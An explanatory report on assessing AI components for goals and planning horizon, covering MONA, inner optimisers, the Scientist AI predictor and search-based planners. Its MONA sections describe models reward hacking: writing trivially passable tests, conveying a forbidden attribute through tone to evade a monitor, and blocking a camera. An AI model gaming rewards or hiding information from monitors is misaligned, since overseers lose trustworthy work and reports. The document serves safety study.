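A developer might also choose short-sighted training to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) reports that current agents often cheat, sometimes against explicit instructions, for example by writing code that contains the expected test answers. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) examines hacks that take several steps, which are harder to catch because an overseer may see nothing wrong with any single step.

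MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the agent to maximise its immediate reward plus its expected later rewards. MONA drops the later rewards, which is the same as setting γ to 0, and adds an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

r<sub>MONA</sub> = r<sup>I</sup> + r<sup>A</sup>

Here r<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and r<sup>A</sup> is the approval, which the overseer has to give without seeing what the action led to. An agent can still learn the first step of a long plan this way, but only if the overseer can understand why that step is a good idea.

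The team at Google DeepMind tried this in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, but nothing checked whether they covered the problem. If the task is to recognise prime numbers, ten tests that all use primes are correct, and a program that always answers "yes" passes them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests like these. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better. Each method had ten runs and used the same rewards. They differed only in whether the reward for the code also adjusted how the model wrote tests.

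In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers made up the data so that the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and the applicant's nationality 100% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Over five runs, the ordinary method produced models that almost never triggered the monitor but still scored higher than they could have without the nationality. They had learned to convey it through the tone of the summary. One model described a Welsh teacher's finances kindly and an otherwise identical English teacher's finances with suspicion. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, these models did much worse, which confirmed that their decisions depended on nationality. The MONA models scored about as well as possible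 without that information, and the swap made no difference to them.

The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can get both boxes into the hole and earn the reward twice. The researchers could vary the horizon here, and agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera while the one-step agent did not.

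The method depends heavily on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers approved each summary according to how well it worked for a copy of the decision-maker that training no longer changed. The model went back to hiding nationality in the tone, even though it was still optimising only one step. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options. At the safe end, the overseer predicts whether an action will help. At the other end, the overseer lets the whole plan play out and rewards the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. A developer who says "we optimise only one step" therefore also needs to explain how the approval is produced.

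*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) followed up the camera experiment. In the data released with the original work, the agent hacked in 91.5% of cases under ordinary reinforcement learning and in none under MONA, where it behaved as intended in 99.9%. Those figures rely on a perfect overseer, so Heath replaced it with models that had learned to recognise good and bad behaviour. In the best of these runs the agent never hacked either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because the run had 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original, and an agent that can barely push a box into a hole has had little chance to discover how to exploit the camera.

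MONA doesn't prevent one-step hacks, such as flattering the person who gives the approval. It also stops an agent from learning excellent strategies that no overseer would understand in advance. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for today's systems. For someone judging a design, the experiments are most useful as evidence that the horizon of the training signal changes what a model learns, even when the rewards stay the same.

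### Components that share a signal

In the loan task, one model did two jobs, and the reward for the second job changed how it did the first. The same thing can happen between separate components if a developer trains them jointly. Suppose the battery assistant's predictor outputs an estimate p, the scorer turns p into a rating S, and the developer adjusts both to reduce one shared loss L, a measure of how badly whole projects turned out. Training works out how to change the predictor's parameters, θ, by multiplying the effects along the chain:

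∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂S × ∂S/∂p × ∂p/∂θ

This formula doesn't include the battery's measured ageing. If an additive will last 480 cycles but projects go better when the scorer receives 520, training moves the estimate towards 520. The component is still called a "predictor" and still outputs a number of cycles, but training has adjusted it to produce successful projects. If those projects succeeded because they kept the test bench booked, the predictor will learn to overrate experiments that keep the bench booked.

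A developer can prevent this by training the predictor only on its own errors and treating p as a fixed number when training the scorer. But even when components are trained separately, one component's training signal can still depend on another's behavior. In the loan task, the decision-maker was frozen, but the model writing the summaries still learned to steer it because the writer's reward depended on what the decision-maker did next. So an assessor should ask whether a component's score depends on what other components do with its output, as well as whether they were trained together.

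### Learned inner optimisation

Everything so far concerns what training rewards, but a model could learn to pursue something else that happened to earn the same rewards. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) analysed the case in which a trained model is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call such a model a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below", because it sits below the training process that produced it.

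Training doesn't always favour an inner search. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, so a model gains nothing by searching. The case for searching gets stronger as tasks become more varied. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Training has a total amount of optimisation P to spend on N different kinds of task. It can spend f(x) of this on building an inner search of strength x, which works on every task, and divide the rest into specific habits for each one. Each task then gets

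(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P = 1,000 and a search of strength 10 uses 200 of it. With 10 kinds of task, each task gets 1,000/10 = 100 from habits alone and 800/10 + 10 = 90 with the search, so the search isn't worth building. With 100 kinds of task, each gets 1,000/100 = 10 from habits alone and 800/100 + 10 = 18 with the search, so the search is worth building. The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that habits learned for one task don't help with another, which is often false.

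Other conditions also favour a search. A general method for solving mazes can take less space to store than a list of every turn in one long maze, so training that is biased towards simple models may favour the search. Predicting people may require a model to represent how they pursue goals, and it could reuse that machinery. Memory also helps, because a search has to store its intermediate results. A penalty on computing time makes a search less likely. A large language model that reasons in writing meets most of the conditions that favour a search, but whether a particular model contains one depends on its internals.

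Hubinger and colleagues use a maze to explain why the inner objective might be wrong. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and all the doors in training are red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things get identical rewards, so training doesn't favour either. When the doors are blue and there are red objects elsewhere, the second agent will skilfully go to the wrong place. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguishes it from goal misspecification, where the reward itself was wrong. The underlying principle, according to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that training favours whatever motivations lead to behaviour that gets those motivations selected, and quite different motivations can do this.

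A model's planning horizon could also differ from the one used in training. A model trained with γ = 0 might contain a search that looks a hundred steps ahead, as long as this didn't lower its reward at any single step. The training creates no incentive to develop such a search for the sake of later rewards, but the search might develop because it helps with the current step, or the model might have already learned it through imitation. Farquhar and colleagues accept a version of this point, writing that MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee what the agent will do, since a model might have picked up a tendency to hack rewards in another part of its training.

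This argument gives some support to designs built from limited parts. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training many separate services on narrow tasks, along the lines of Drexler's proposal, might make inner optimisers less likely. This support applies only if the developer trained each part on a narrow task. A general language model used in a narrow role has had the varied training that, according to the argument, may make inner optimisers more likely.

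### What to ask the developer

An assessor can turn this into four questions to ask about every component, including any general model a component was made from.

- Which signals adjusted it, at every stage? "It only predicts" is a good answer for a model fitted to old test data. For a language model, the answer should also cover the human text it imitated, any training on tasks, and any training on approval, with an account of who or what gave the approval and whether they saw the results first.
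- Over what horizon did rewards count? The developer should give γ, the length of a step in real time, and the point at which an episode ended. If the design relies on a hard limit, ask whether rewards beyond it counted for nothing or just for less.
- Which parts were trained together? Ask whether one loss adjusted several components, and whether any component's score depended on what another did with its output. The second can be true when the answer to the first is no.
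- How were checkpoints and settings selected? Ask how many versions the developer compared, on what measure, and how often. If the measure was a business result or a completed project, the component went through selection for outcomes, even if nobody ever gave it a reward.

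## Judging the most developed case: the Scientist AI predictor

Few developers could answer those four questions in a way that rules out a goal, but the Scientist AI is an attempt to design a component whose developer could. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* set out the idea in 2025 without equations. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a formal argument about the central part of the design, a predictor that should have no preference about what its predictions cause.

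### Two of the three ingredients of agency

In the proposal, agency has three ingredients, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, contrasts a scale, which can only display a weight, with a language model that can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

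LawZero's researchers argue that a system needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent and want a great deal, but cannot act on it. The Scientist AI keeps the intelligence and limits the other two. Its predictor can only output probabilities, and its training should leave it without preferences. In theory one limit would be enough, but neither is absolute, so the researchers want both.

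The limit on affordances restricts the predictor's influence less than it seems to, because people act on the probabilities it gives. Most of the argument therefore depends on the predictor's lack of goal-directedness, which LawZero defines very broadly. Under this definition, a photo classifier has a preference if its designer made errors on one label count double, even though it would never search for another way to achieve anything. A predictor that lacked goal-directedness even in this broad sense would easily satisfy claim A, that no component pursues goals.

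### From text to a guarded answer

The Scientist AI pipeline begins with a step its designers call contextualisation, which rewrites the training text to keep the predictor from imitating people. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven theorems go into the data as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the false claim "the Earth is flat" becomes "the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which can be true. Even a million such records would only give the predictor more information about the people who make the claim.

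Whether the claim itself is true becomes an unobserved variable for the predictor to estimate. Suppose a supplier says that its additive doubles a battery's life. The design requires "the additive doubles battery life" to be among the possible explanations for the supplier saying so, next to others such as wanting to sell it. Say that one additive in ten works this well, and that suppliers make the claim 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false. The probability that this one works is then

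0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 1/7, or about 14%.

The brochure has hardly changed the probability that the additive works. If the lab then runs its own test, which comes out positive for 90% of working additives and 5% of the others, a positive result raises the probability to 75%.

This is a Bayesian calculation. It starts from a prior, the probabilities before seeing any data, and ends with a posterior, the probabilities afterwards. The predictor, Q, is a neural network that takes a statement y and a context x and approximates

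P<sub>n</sub>(y | x) = P<sub>0</sub>(y | x, D<sub>n</sub>)

where P<sub>0</sub> is the prior and D<sub>n</sub> is the set of n recast records. The prior favours theories with short descriptions. Each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability, so a theory that needs 10 extra bits to describe a hidden agenda starts out 1,024 times less likely. Q keeps no memory between queries.

A second model, the explainer, proposes hypotheses that might bear on a query. Q estimates how likely each one is, and the system averages over them. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to a mathematician checking a proof by someone untrustworthy, since a valid proof is valid whoever wrote it. The comparison is imperfect because the average depends on which hypotheses the explainer proposes, and selectively omitting some could bias the answer. Bengio and colleagues count the explainer's contribution as part of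 Q, so their safety argument has to cover it too.

Finally, a scaffold decides what to release. It uses Q to estimate the probability of some harmful event if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. It then compares the two probabilities in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Going from a 0.1% to a 0.2% chance of harm adds about 0.69, and so does going from 30% to 46%. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α, the system returns "noprediction". LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. Q estimates a 55% chance that they would, but the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no answer.

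The guardrail is the same predictor applied to a different question. If Q underestimates a type of harm, the guardrail will let that harm through. The safety argument has to show that this failure is unlikely.

### Training that ignores consequences

The predictor's training must be consequence-invariant, which means the effects of its outputs on the world never influence how developers adjust or select it. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, adds that anticipated effects must not influence training either. A predictor with a good model of the world might predict that a biased forecast would lead its engineers to give it more computing power, which would reduce its future errors. Training therefore must not score it on the errors it predicts it will make after release.

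Events after release can still enter the data for a later version as ordinary observations. This creates a slow loop, because one version's predictions change the world that the next version learns from. But the loop carries no reward, unlike the population-based training in Krueger's experiments, which copied the learners that did best.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition based on symmetry. If the prior cannot distinguish two futures, swapping them should make no difference to the predictor. They illustrate this with a point that moves in steps along a line. The predictor publishes the probability that the next step goes right. If that probability is between 1/4 and 3/4, the point then goes right with exactly that probability. Every forecast in this range is accurate, so a predictor could steer the point without making an error.

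An invariant predictor can't steer towards +5, because it would have to favour going right at both −3 and +3. Left and right are mirror images here, so a predictor that favours right at −3 must favour left equally at +3. It could still steer towards 0, which requires favouring right at −3 and left at +3.

The exception matters because most outcomes people care about have no mirror image. For example, a world in which the lab gets its funding differs in many ways from one in which it doesn't, and a prior would reflect those differences. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist, which they do not analyse. They also say that the formal property is hard to test from outside and that its exact relation to the plain rule needs more work. An assessor can at least check the plain rule by reading the training code and finding out how the developer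 chose between checkpoints.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast can make it come true. Suppose the battery lab will assign its full staff to an additive if the published chance of success is at least 50%, and one chemist otherwise. The project has a 95% chance of success with the full staff and a 20% chance with one chemist. A published forecast of either 95% or 20% would then be accurate.

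If training scored the predictor on its average squared error after publication, the 95% forecast would have an error of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and the 20% forecast an error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The predictor would learn to forecast success because success is easier to predict. If full staffing raised the chance only to 60%, the error for that forecast would be 0.24, and the predictor would learn to give the 20% forecast, which would discourage the lab from trying. LawZero compares the problem to a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match.

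Consequence-invariant training removes this score. The predictor instead learns to answer questions of the form "what would the chance of success be if the system published q?" for many values of q. The scaffold then looks for a value that remains correct once published:

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

Here "do" means that publication is treated as an action, not as evidence about the past. In the example, both 0.95 and 0.2 solve the equation, so the scaffold has to choose between them by explicit, audited criteria, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm. Sometimes the equation has no solution. This could happen if a high forecast made the chemists complacent and a low one made them work harder. The scaffold would then choose a number that came close to solving it.

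An older proposal, the counterfactual oracle, avoids the choice. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes asking how probable an event would be if the answer had no influence, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. The predictor then gains nothing by influencing its readers. But suppose that, without any forecast, the lab would assign half its staff and have a 60% chance of success. The oracle answers 60%, which is correct only if nobody reads it. When the lab reads it and assigns everybody, the chance rises to 95%.

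A hidden preference could also determine the predictor's answer when the hypothetical contradicts the data. The hypothetical then has probability zero, so the conditional probability is 0/0 and any answer fits. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such counterfactuals accurately remains an open problem.

With either method, the predictor has no reason to favour one future, but with the fixed-point method, the scaffold's selection rule now determines whether the additive gets one chemist or the full staff. This is an improvement because people can read a rule more easily than a network's weights, but an assessor still has to read it.

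### The bound on dangerous predictors

An exact posterior might be harmless, but training only approximates it, and developers have to stop training at some point. The main theorem limits the chance that the resulting predictor is dangerous. Designers first name a harmful event. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem defines this increase using the posterior's estimate of harm, which could be wrong.

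Bengio and colleagues then sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss, which here measures their overall disagreement with the posterior. They prove that at every step of training

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>

R<sub>shell</sub> is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band, among the predictors that random initialisation would produce. C<sub>bad</sub> is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction within any band.

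Here is an invented example with three bands. At initialisation, the dangerous fractions are 1, 2 and 4 in a million, so R<sub>shell</sub> is 4 in a million. Suppose training can multiply each fraction by at most 50. The bound is then 50 × 0.000004 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. If training has a 10%, 30% and 60% chance of being in the three bands at some step, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most

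50 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 4) / 1,000,000 = 0.000155

which is below the bound, as it must be. The proof is this same calculation with letters in place of numbers. If C<sub>bad</sub> were 250,000, the bound would be 1 and would tell us nothing. The theorem is correct, but its value depends entirely on how large the two terms are, and nobody can currently calculate either.

The paper argues that R<sub>shell</sub> is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In its example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup> = 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. Bengio makes the same point with Go. If one move in a hundred is good, a random player has a 10<sup>−200</sup> chance of making 100 good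 moves in a row.

These figures depend almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. The same weights produce all of a network's answers, so its errors often share a cause. A single misconception, such as the belief that gradual influence never harms anybody, could lead to all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a hundred had that misconception, one in a hundred would be dangerous. Similarly, a Go program that has learned the game can play well without getting lucky 100 separate times.

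Bengio and colleagues say that their figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. An appendix replaces it with a more careful estimate, in which the dangerous fraction of a band is at most

exp(K + K<sup>μ</sup> + log N − dΨ)

Training responds to certain features, and K measures how well these happen to pick out dangerous predictors. K<sup>μ</sup> measures how much random initialisation favours dangerous predictors. N is the number of different patterns of error that would cause the harm, and dΨ measures how rare each pattern is. To take invented values, if K is 20, K<sup>μ</sup> is 10, log N is 30 and dΨ is 100, the result is e<sup>−40</sup>, which is negligible. If dΨ is 60 instead, the result is 1. The authors expect dΨ to outweigh the other terms because d is roughly the number of possible queries, which is astronomically large. But they concede that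 dΨ could shrink drastically if the harmful errors lie in directions along which predictors commonly vary, as a shared misconception might.

The case for a small C<sub>bad</sub> relies on consequence-invariant training. Since no signal points towards dangerous predictors, training could favour them only by accident. This is a good reason to expect less danger than from training on outcomes, but it doesn't show how small C<sub>bad</sub> is.

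A reader of the 2025 paper had already raised the case of drawing a network's weights at random until one network happens to have a low loss. This procedure doesn't reward consequences, but the reader doubted that people would think it safer than ordinary training. Among the predictors that this procedure would find in the worst band, R<sub>shell</sub> is the fraction that are dangerous, so anyone who shares the reader's doubt has reason to question the theorem's main premise. Sampling can't easily show whether R<sub>shell</sub> is small, because random networks almost never predict well. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands. Finding many would refute a claim that R<sub>shell</sub> is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

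### What the proof takes for granted

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the paper's model |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub> | Proved, if C<sub>bad</sub> is finite |
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss | Argued informally |
| Training does not concentrate on them | Argued from the lack of a signal rewarding consequences |
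| The training objective is lowest only at the posterior | Required of any implementation |
| Factual statements keep their intended meaning for the predictor | Assumed, with proposed tests |
| The exact posterior, behind the guardrail, is safe over a whole deployment | Assumed |

The last row is easy to overlook because the guardrail checks every answer. Suppose α is 0.01 and the system gives 1,000 answers that each add 0.009 to the log-odds of the same harm. Every answer passes, but if the effects add up, they raise the log-odds by 9. That multiplies the odds by about 8,100, from one in a million to roughly one in 120. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and suggest a risk budget for the whole deployment, but leave the details to future work.

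They also offer a simpler result for readers who reject the premise about C<sub>bad</sub>. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior. This result still needs the assumption in the last row, and it applies only in the limit, whereas any real predictor has finite training.

The paper explicitly excludes agentic scaffolds built on the predictor, people who misuse honest answers, interactions between several predictors, and harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It specifies what contextualisation has to achieve but gives no finished method, although the whole argument assumes contextualised data. A theorem is easy to tell apart from a tweet, but a lot of useful text mixes measurements with interpretation. Recording all of that text as claims would leave few facts to learn from directly.

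The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, though it proposes some, such as checking whether the predictor gives consistent answers when a question is paraphrased or translated, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X". Fornasiere and colleagues say the system is being built, with tests of each component at increasing scale. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components.

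### Where critics disagree

A critic opened the forum discussion of the 2025 paper by objecting that it separates agents from non-agents too sharply. One example was the chess-move grader that becomes a player once a script acts on its grades. The critic also expected that a powerful system forming hypotheses about the world would form some about itself. In the critic's view, something equivalent to a persistent goal could then arise wherever the system's picture of the world was wrong, even without hidden intentions.

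A defender replied that agency comes in degrees, and that training on distant outcomes is much more likely to produce it than training on a score for the outputs themselves. The critic agreed, and thought the proposals were a step in the right direction, but expected nearly all of them to fail against superhuman abilities. Another reader added that safer training might need more computing power to reach the same ability, and that the extra computing power might bring back some of the agency. The defender's argument seems right to me, but it only supports the conclusion that such a system is less likely to have goals, and claim A is that it has none.

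An inner optimiser, a search process inside the network with its own objective, could also arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues answer that the theorem holds whether dangerous errors come from an inner optimiser or from plain inaccuracy, because either way they have to form a coordinated pattern, and such patterns are rare. But an inner optimiser is the kind of shared cause that coordinates many errors, so this reply depends on inner optimisers with harmful objectives being rare among accurate predictors.

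The 2025 paper's point about 10 extra bits shows that the posterior assigns little probability to theories with hidden agendas, but it doesn't settle what the network's weights contain either.

A related problem is eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it has inferred internally. The explainer helps by putting reasons into words, and the objective penalises reasons that don't fit together. Bengio says that the predictor might still leave out something it has inferred, but that with enough data and computing power its confident answers can be trusted. That would often be enough for a guardrail, which can block an action whenever the predictor's answer is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge that never appears in words remains a problem.

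Another reader wrote that anyone who acts on the system's advice has made it an agent. The defender replied that an agent selects its outputs for their results, so they would change if people were going to respond differently, whereas a truthful predictor's answer about a chemical reaction stays the same whatever the chemist does next. This is essentially the test of adapting to changed circumstances from the start of the report, and the predictor passes it. A reader then asked about someone who requests code for a robot and installs whatever comes back. The predictor may still be selecting for truth in that case, but the combination of predictor, question and robot could steer towards an outcome. Both sides can be right, because the defender counts only the predictor as the system, while the readers also count whoever or whatever acts on its answers.

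Bengio has since moved towards using the predictor to build agents. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that the same honest predictor could supply an agent's policy and that similar mathematics would show that the agent is safe. The July paper leaves such agents to future work, so its theorem doesn't show that they would be safe.

Wiblin also raised the objection that the approach may arrive too late, since LawZero had raised about $35 million and training a predictor at the scale of the leading models would cost billions. Bengio replied that even a 1% chance of everybody dying would justify the attempt, and that a guardrail for existing agents could come first. The quick way to build that guardrail is to adapt an existing language model. But the Scientist AI predictor described in the 2026 paper does not start from a pre-trained language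 model, so the paper's safety argument does not cover the version most likely to arrive in time. Adapting an existing model could still help show whether the new objective improves honesty.

Some critics doubt that the approach could catch up. One argued that a system that never acts cannot tell causes from correlations, so laboratories that let their AI experiment would stay ahead. One reply was that a few assumptions help a lot, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually use causal language correctly. The design also allows people or the scaffold to run experiments and give the predictor the results. These points answer the claim that such a system could never learn causes, but it might still learn them more slowly than an AI that runs its own experiments.

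### The claim this argument supports

The argument supports claim A for one component under certain conditions, but nobody has yet shown that a real system meets them. It is still the best available case for that claim, because it specifies which training signals to exclude and which assumptions could be false. A developer can't apply it to an ordinary language model, even one used in a narrow role, because that model learned from human text that had not been recast, and usually from rewards as well.

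It does not establish claim B, that the assembled system pursues no unassigned goal. Suppose the battery lab replaced its predictor with a perfect Scientist AI. The scorer would be unchanged, so the assistant would still hoard the test bench. A guardrail might stop it, but only if the designers had listed hoarding as a harm.

Nothing in the design supports Claim C, a limit on how far ahead the system plans. The guardrail has to estimate harms that may be years away, so the design needs a predictor that can forecast years ahead. Whether the system plans that far ahead depends on how the scaffold uses the forecasts.

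## Tracing how connected components plan further than any one of them

A forecast becomes part of a plan when something compares it with other forecasts and acts on the comparison. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) points out that a model which predicts well still can't choose an action, because something also has to evaluate which futures are desirable. A simple planner needs three parts, none of which plans by itself: a world model that predicts one step, a scorer that rates the result, and a loop that tries sequences of steps and keeps the best.

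### A search that finds what one step misses

Suppose the battery assistant has time for three more steps, and the scorer rates each result as follows:

| Situation | Step | Gain | Next situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Retest a known additive | 1 | Finished |
| Start | Calibrate the bench | 0 | Calibrated |
| Calibrated | Make a new mixture | 0 | Mixture ready |
| Mixture ready | Test the mixture | 10 | Finished |

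If the loop looks one step ahead, it compares ratings of 1 and 0 and retests the known additive. Looking two steps ahead leads to the same choice, because calibrating the bench and making the mixture still add up to 0. At three steps, the loop finds a sequence worth 0 + 0 + 10 = 10 and starts by calibrating the bench. As in the earlier three-experiment search, only the loop has changed, and here it adds up the ratings along each sequence and compares the totals.

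The computation this takes grows quickly. With three options at each of five steps there are 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 sequences, and with ten steps there are 59,049. Engineers therefore prune, dropping some sequences before finishing them.

Beam search keeps only the few partial sequences with the best totals so far. If it keeps three, it makes 3 predictions for the first step and 9 for each of the other four, or 39 in all. Trying every sequence would take 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363. But a beam that keeps only one sequence would drop calibration at the first step, because its total so far is 0. A wider beam doesn't remove the problem. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any width, there is a task in which the beam drops the best sequence immediately.

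Monte Carlo tree search is more careful. It simulates many sequences, spends most of its effort on steps that have gone well, and sometimes returns to steps it has neglected. In one common version, the next simulation goes to the step with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / (n + 1))

where Q is the step's average result so far, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and c sets how much to explore. Take N = 100 and c = 1. A step that averages 0.6 after 80 tries gets 0.84, while one that averages 0.5 after 5 tries gets 1.38, so the search tries the neglected one next.

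Subgoals can reduce the search even more. A task with three options at each of 16 steps has about 43 million possible sequences. Suppose a planner divides the task into four equal stages and considers three possible subgoals for each. It compares 81 sequences of subgoals, picks one, and then compares 81 sequences of steps within each of the four stages, for a total of 405. This only works if the subgoals are good.

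### Reaching beyond the search depth

A designer who limits the loop to three steps has not limited the system's behaviour to three steps, because the scorer may already take later gains into account. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, defines the value of a situation in terms of the situations that can follow it:

V(s) = max<sub>a</sub> [r(s, a) + γV(f(s, a))]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate gain from step a, f(s, a) is the situation it leads to, and γ is the discount factor. In the example above, with γ = 0.9, "Mixture ready" is worth 10 and "Calibrated" is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. At the start, calibrating is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and retesting is worth 1. If the scorer has learned these values, a loop that looks one step ahead will calibrate the bench to reach a result three steps away.

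The scorer can learn these values without being trained on whole sequences. A common training method compares V(s) with r + γV(s′), where s′ is the next situation, and adjusts V(s) to reduce the difference. Suppose all the values start at zero and each pass goes through the steps in order, fully correcting each value. The first pass sets "Mixture ready" to 10, the second sets "Calibrated" to 9, and the third sets "Start" to 8.1. Each adjustment used only two neighbouring situations, but the value of "Start" now reflects a reward from a later step. A developer therefore can't show that a scorer ignores later rewards just by saying that training only compared one step with the next.

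Replanning also lets a system work towards more distant goals. After each step, the system observes what happened and searches again from there. A battery assistant that plans three experiments ahead could work this way towards one result for 40 experiments, or ten years if each takes three months. It never has to plan ten years ahead, as long as the scorer rates situations higher the closer they are to the goal.

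This fails when the route to the goal first leads away from it. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a study from Meta and several universities, gives an example in which a single-level planner controlled a real robot arm. The planner received a picture of the finished scene and scored each predicted future by its similarity to the picture. Moving a cup required movements that temporarily took the arm further from the goal, so the planner got stuck and failed in all 50 attempts.

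The researchers then added a second world model that predicted in longer jumps. Its first prediction became the subgoal for the original planner, and the success rate rose to 70%. The lower-level model kept the same design and training data, so the improvement came from the added level. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, the benefit was larger for more distant goals. Success rose from 84% to 89% when the goal was 25 time steps away, and from 17% to 61% when it was 75 steps away.

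### How errors add up

Designers sometimes expect a system's mistakes to limit how long a plan it can carry out, so that they don't have to limit it themselves. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one failure ruins the job, a 100-step job succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>). But if each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the same job succeeds about 90% of the time.

A system can also reach 90% without getting better at the individual steps. If it fails at one step in a hundred but notices and repairs nine out of ten failures, only one step in a thousand leaves an unrepaired failure. A simple check after each step can therefore help a lot, although the calculation assumes that failures are independent, which they often aren't.

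Replanning also limits prediction errors, which build up in an imagined sequence because each prediction starts from the one before. A new observation replaces the imagined situation with the real one, and the next plan starts from there. Many short plans can therefore get further than one long plan made at the beginning.

Unreliability is therefore poor support for claim C, that the system cannot plan beyond a stated horizon. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on language-model agents and long tasks, and reports a recurring finding that the scaffold often limits the length of task an agent can complete more than the model does. A developer who improves the scaffold would have to measure the agent's limit again, even if the model stays the same.

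### AlphaZero and MuZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero, published in 2018, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses the probabilities to decide which moves to examine and the estimates to rate the resulting positions, so it rarely has to follow a game to the end. The search uses the rules of the game as its world model. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second and beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program that examined about 60 million.

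DeepMind measured how much search contributed to an earlier Go system, AlphaGo Zero. The network alone had a rating of 3,055, and the same network with search had a rating of 5,185. Every 400 points on that scale multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so the gap implies odds of about 200,000 to one in favor of the version with search.

But 3,055 is also a strong rating for a player that doesn't search, close to that of the program that beat the European Go champion in 2015. The network had learned to predict the moves that the search chose, so it could produce many of them without searching. Removing the search from a trained system of this kind removes only some of its foresight.

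MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, searched without being given the rules of the games. It learned a world model that predicted only what the search used, namely rewards, likely moves and the value of a situation. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and also set records on Atari video games. Its training did not require the simulated situations to resemble a board or a screen, so an assessor who looks for an accurate picture of the world might miss such a model.

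### LeCun's built-in objectives

AlphaZero's objective was safe because it could only make moves in a game. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta, proposed a similar planner for the real world. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, described it as a set of modules:

- The perception module estimates the current state of the world.
- The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
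- The world model predicts the states that would follow.
- The cost module gives each state a number, and lower is better.
- The short-term memory stores states and their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

The actor starts with a rough sequence and gets its total predicted cost. It then calculates how a small change to each action would affect the total, and improves the sequence over several rounds. The system carries out the first action or the first few, observes the result and plans again. The cost of a state is

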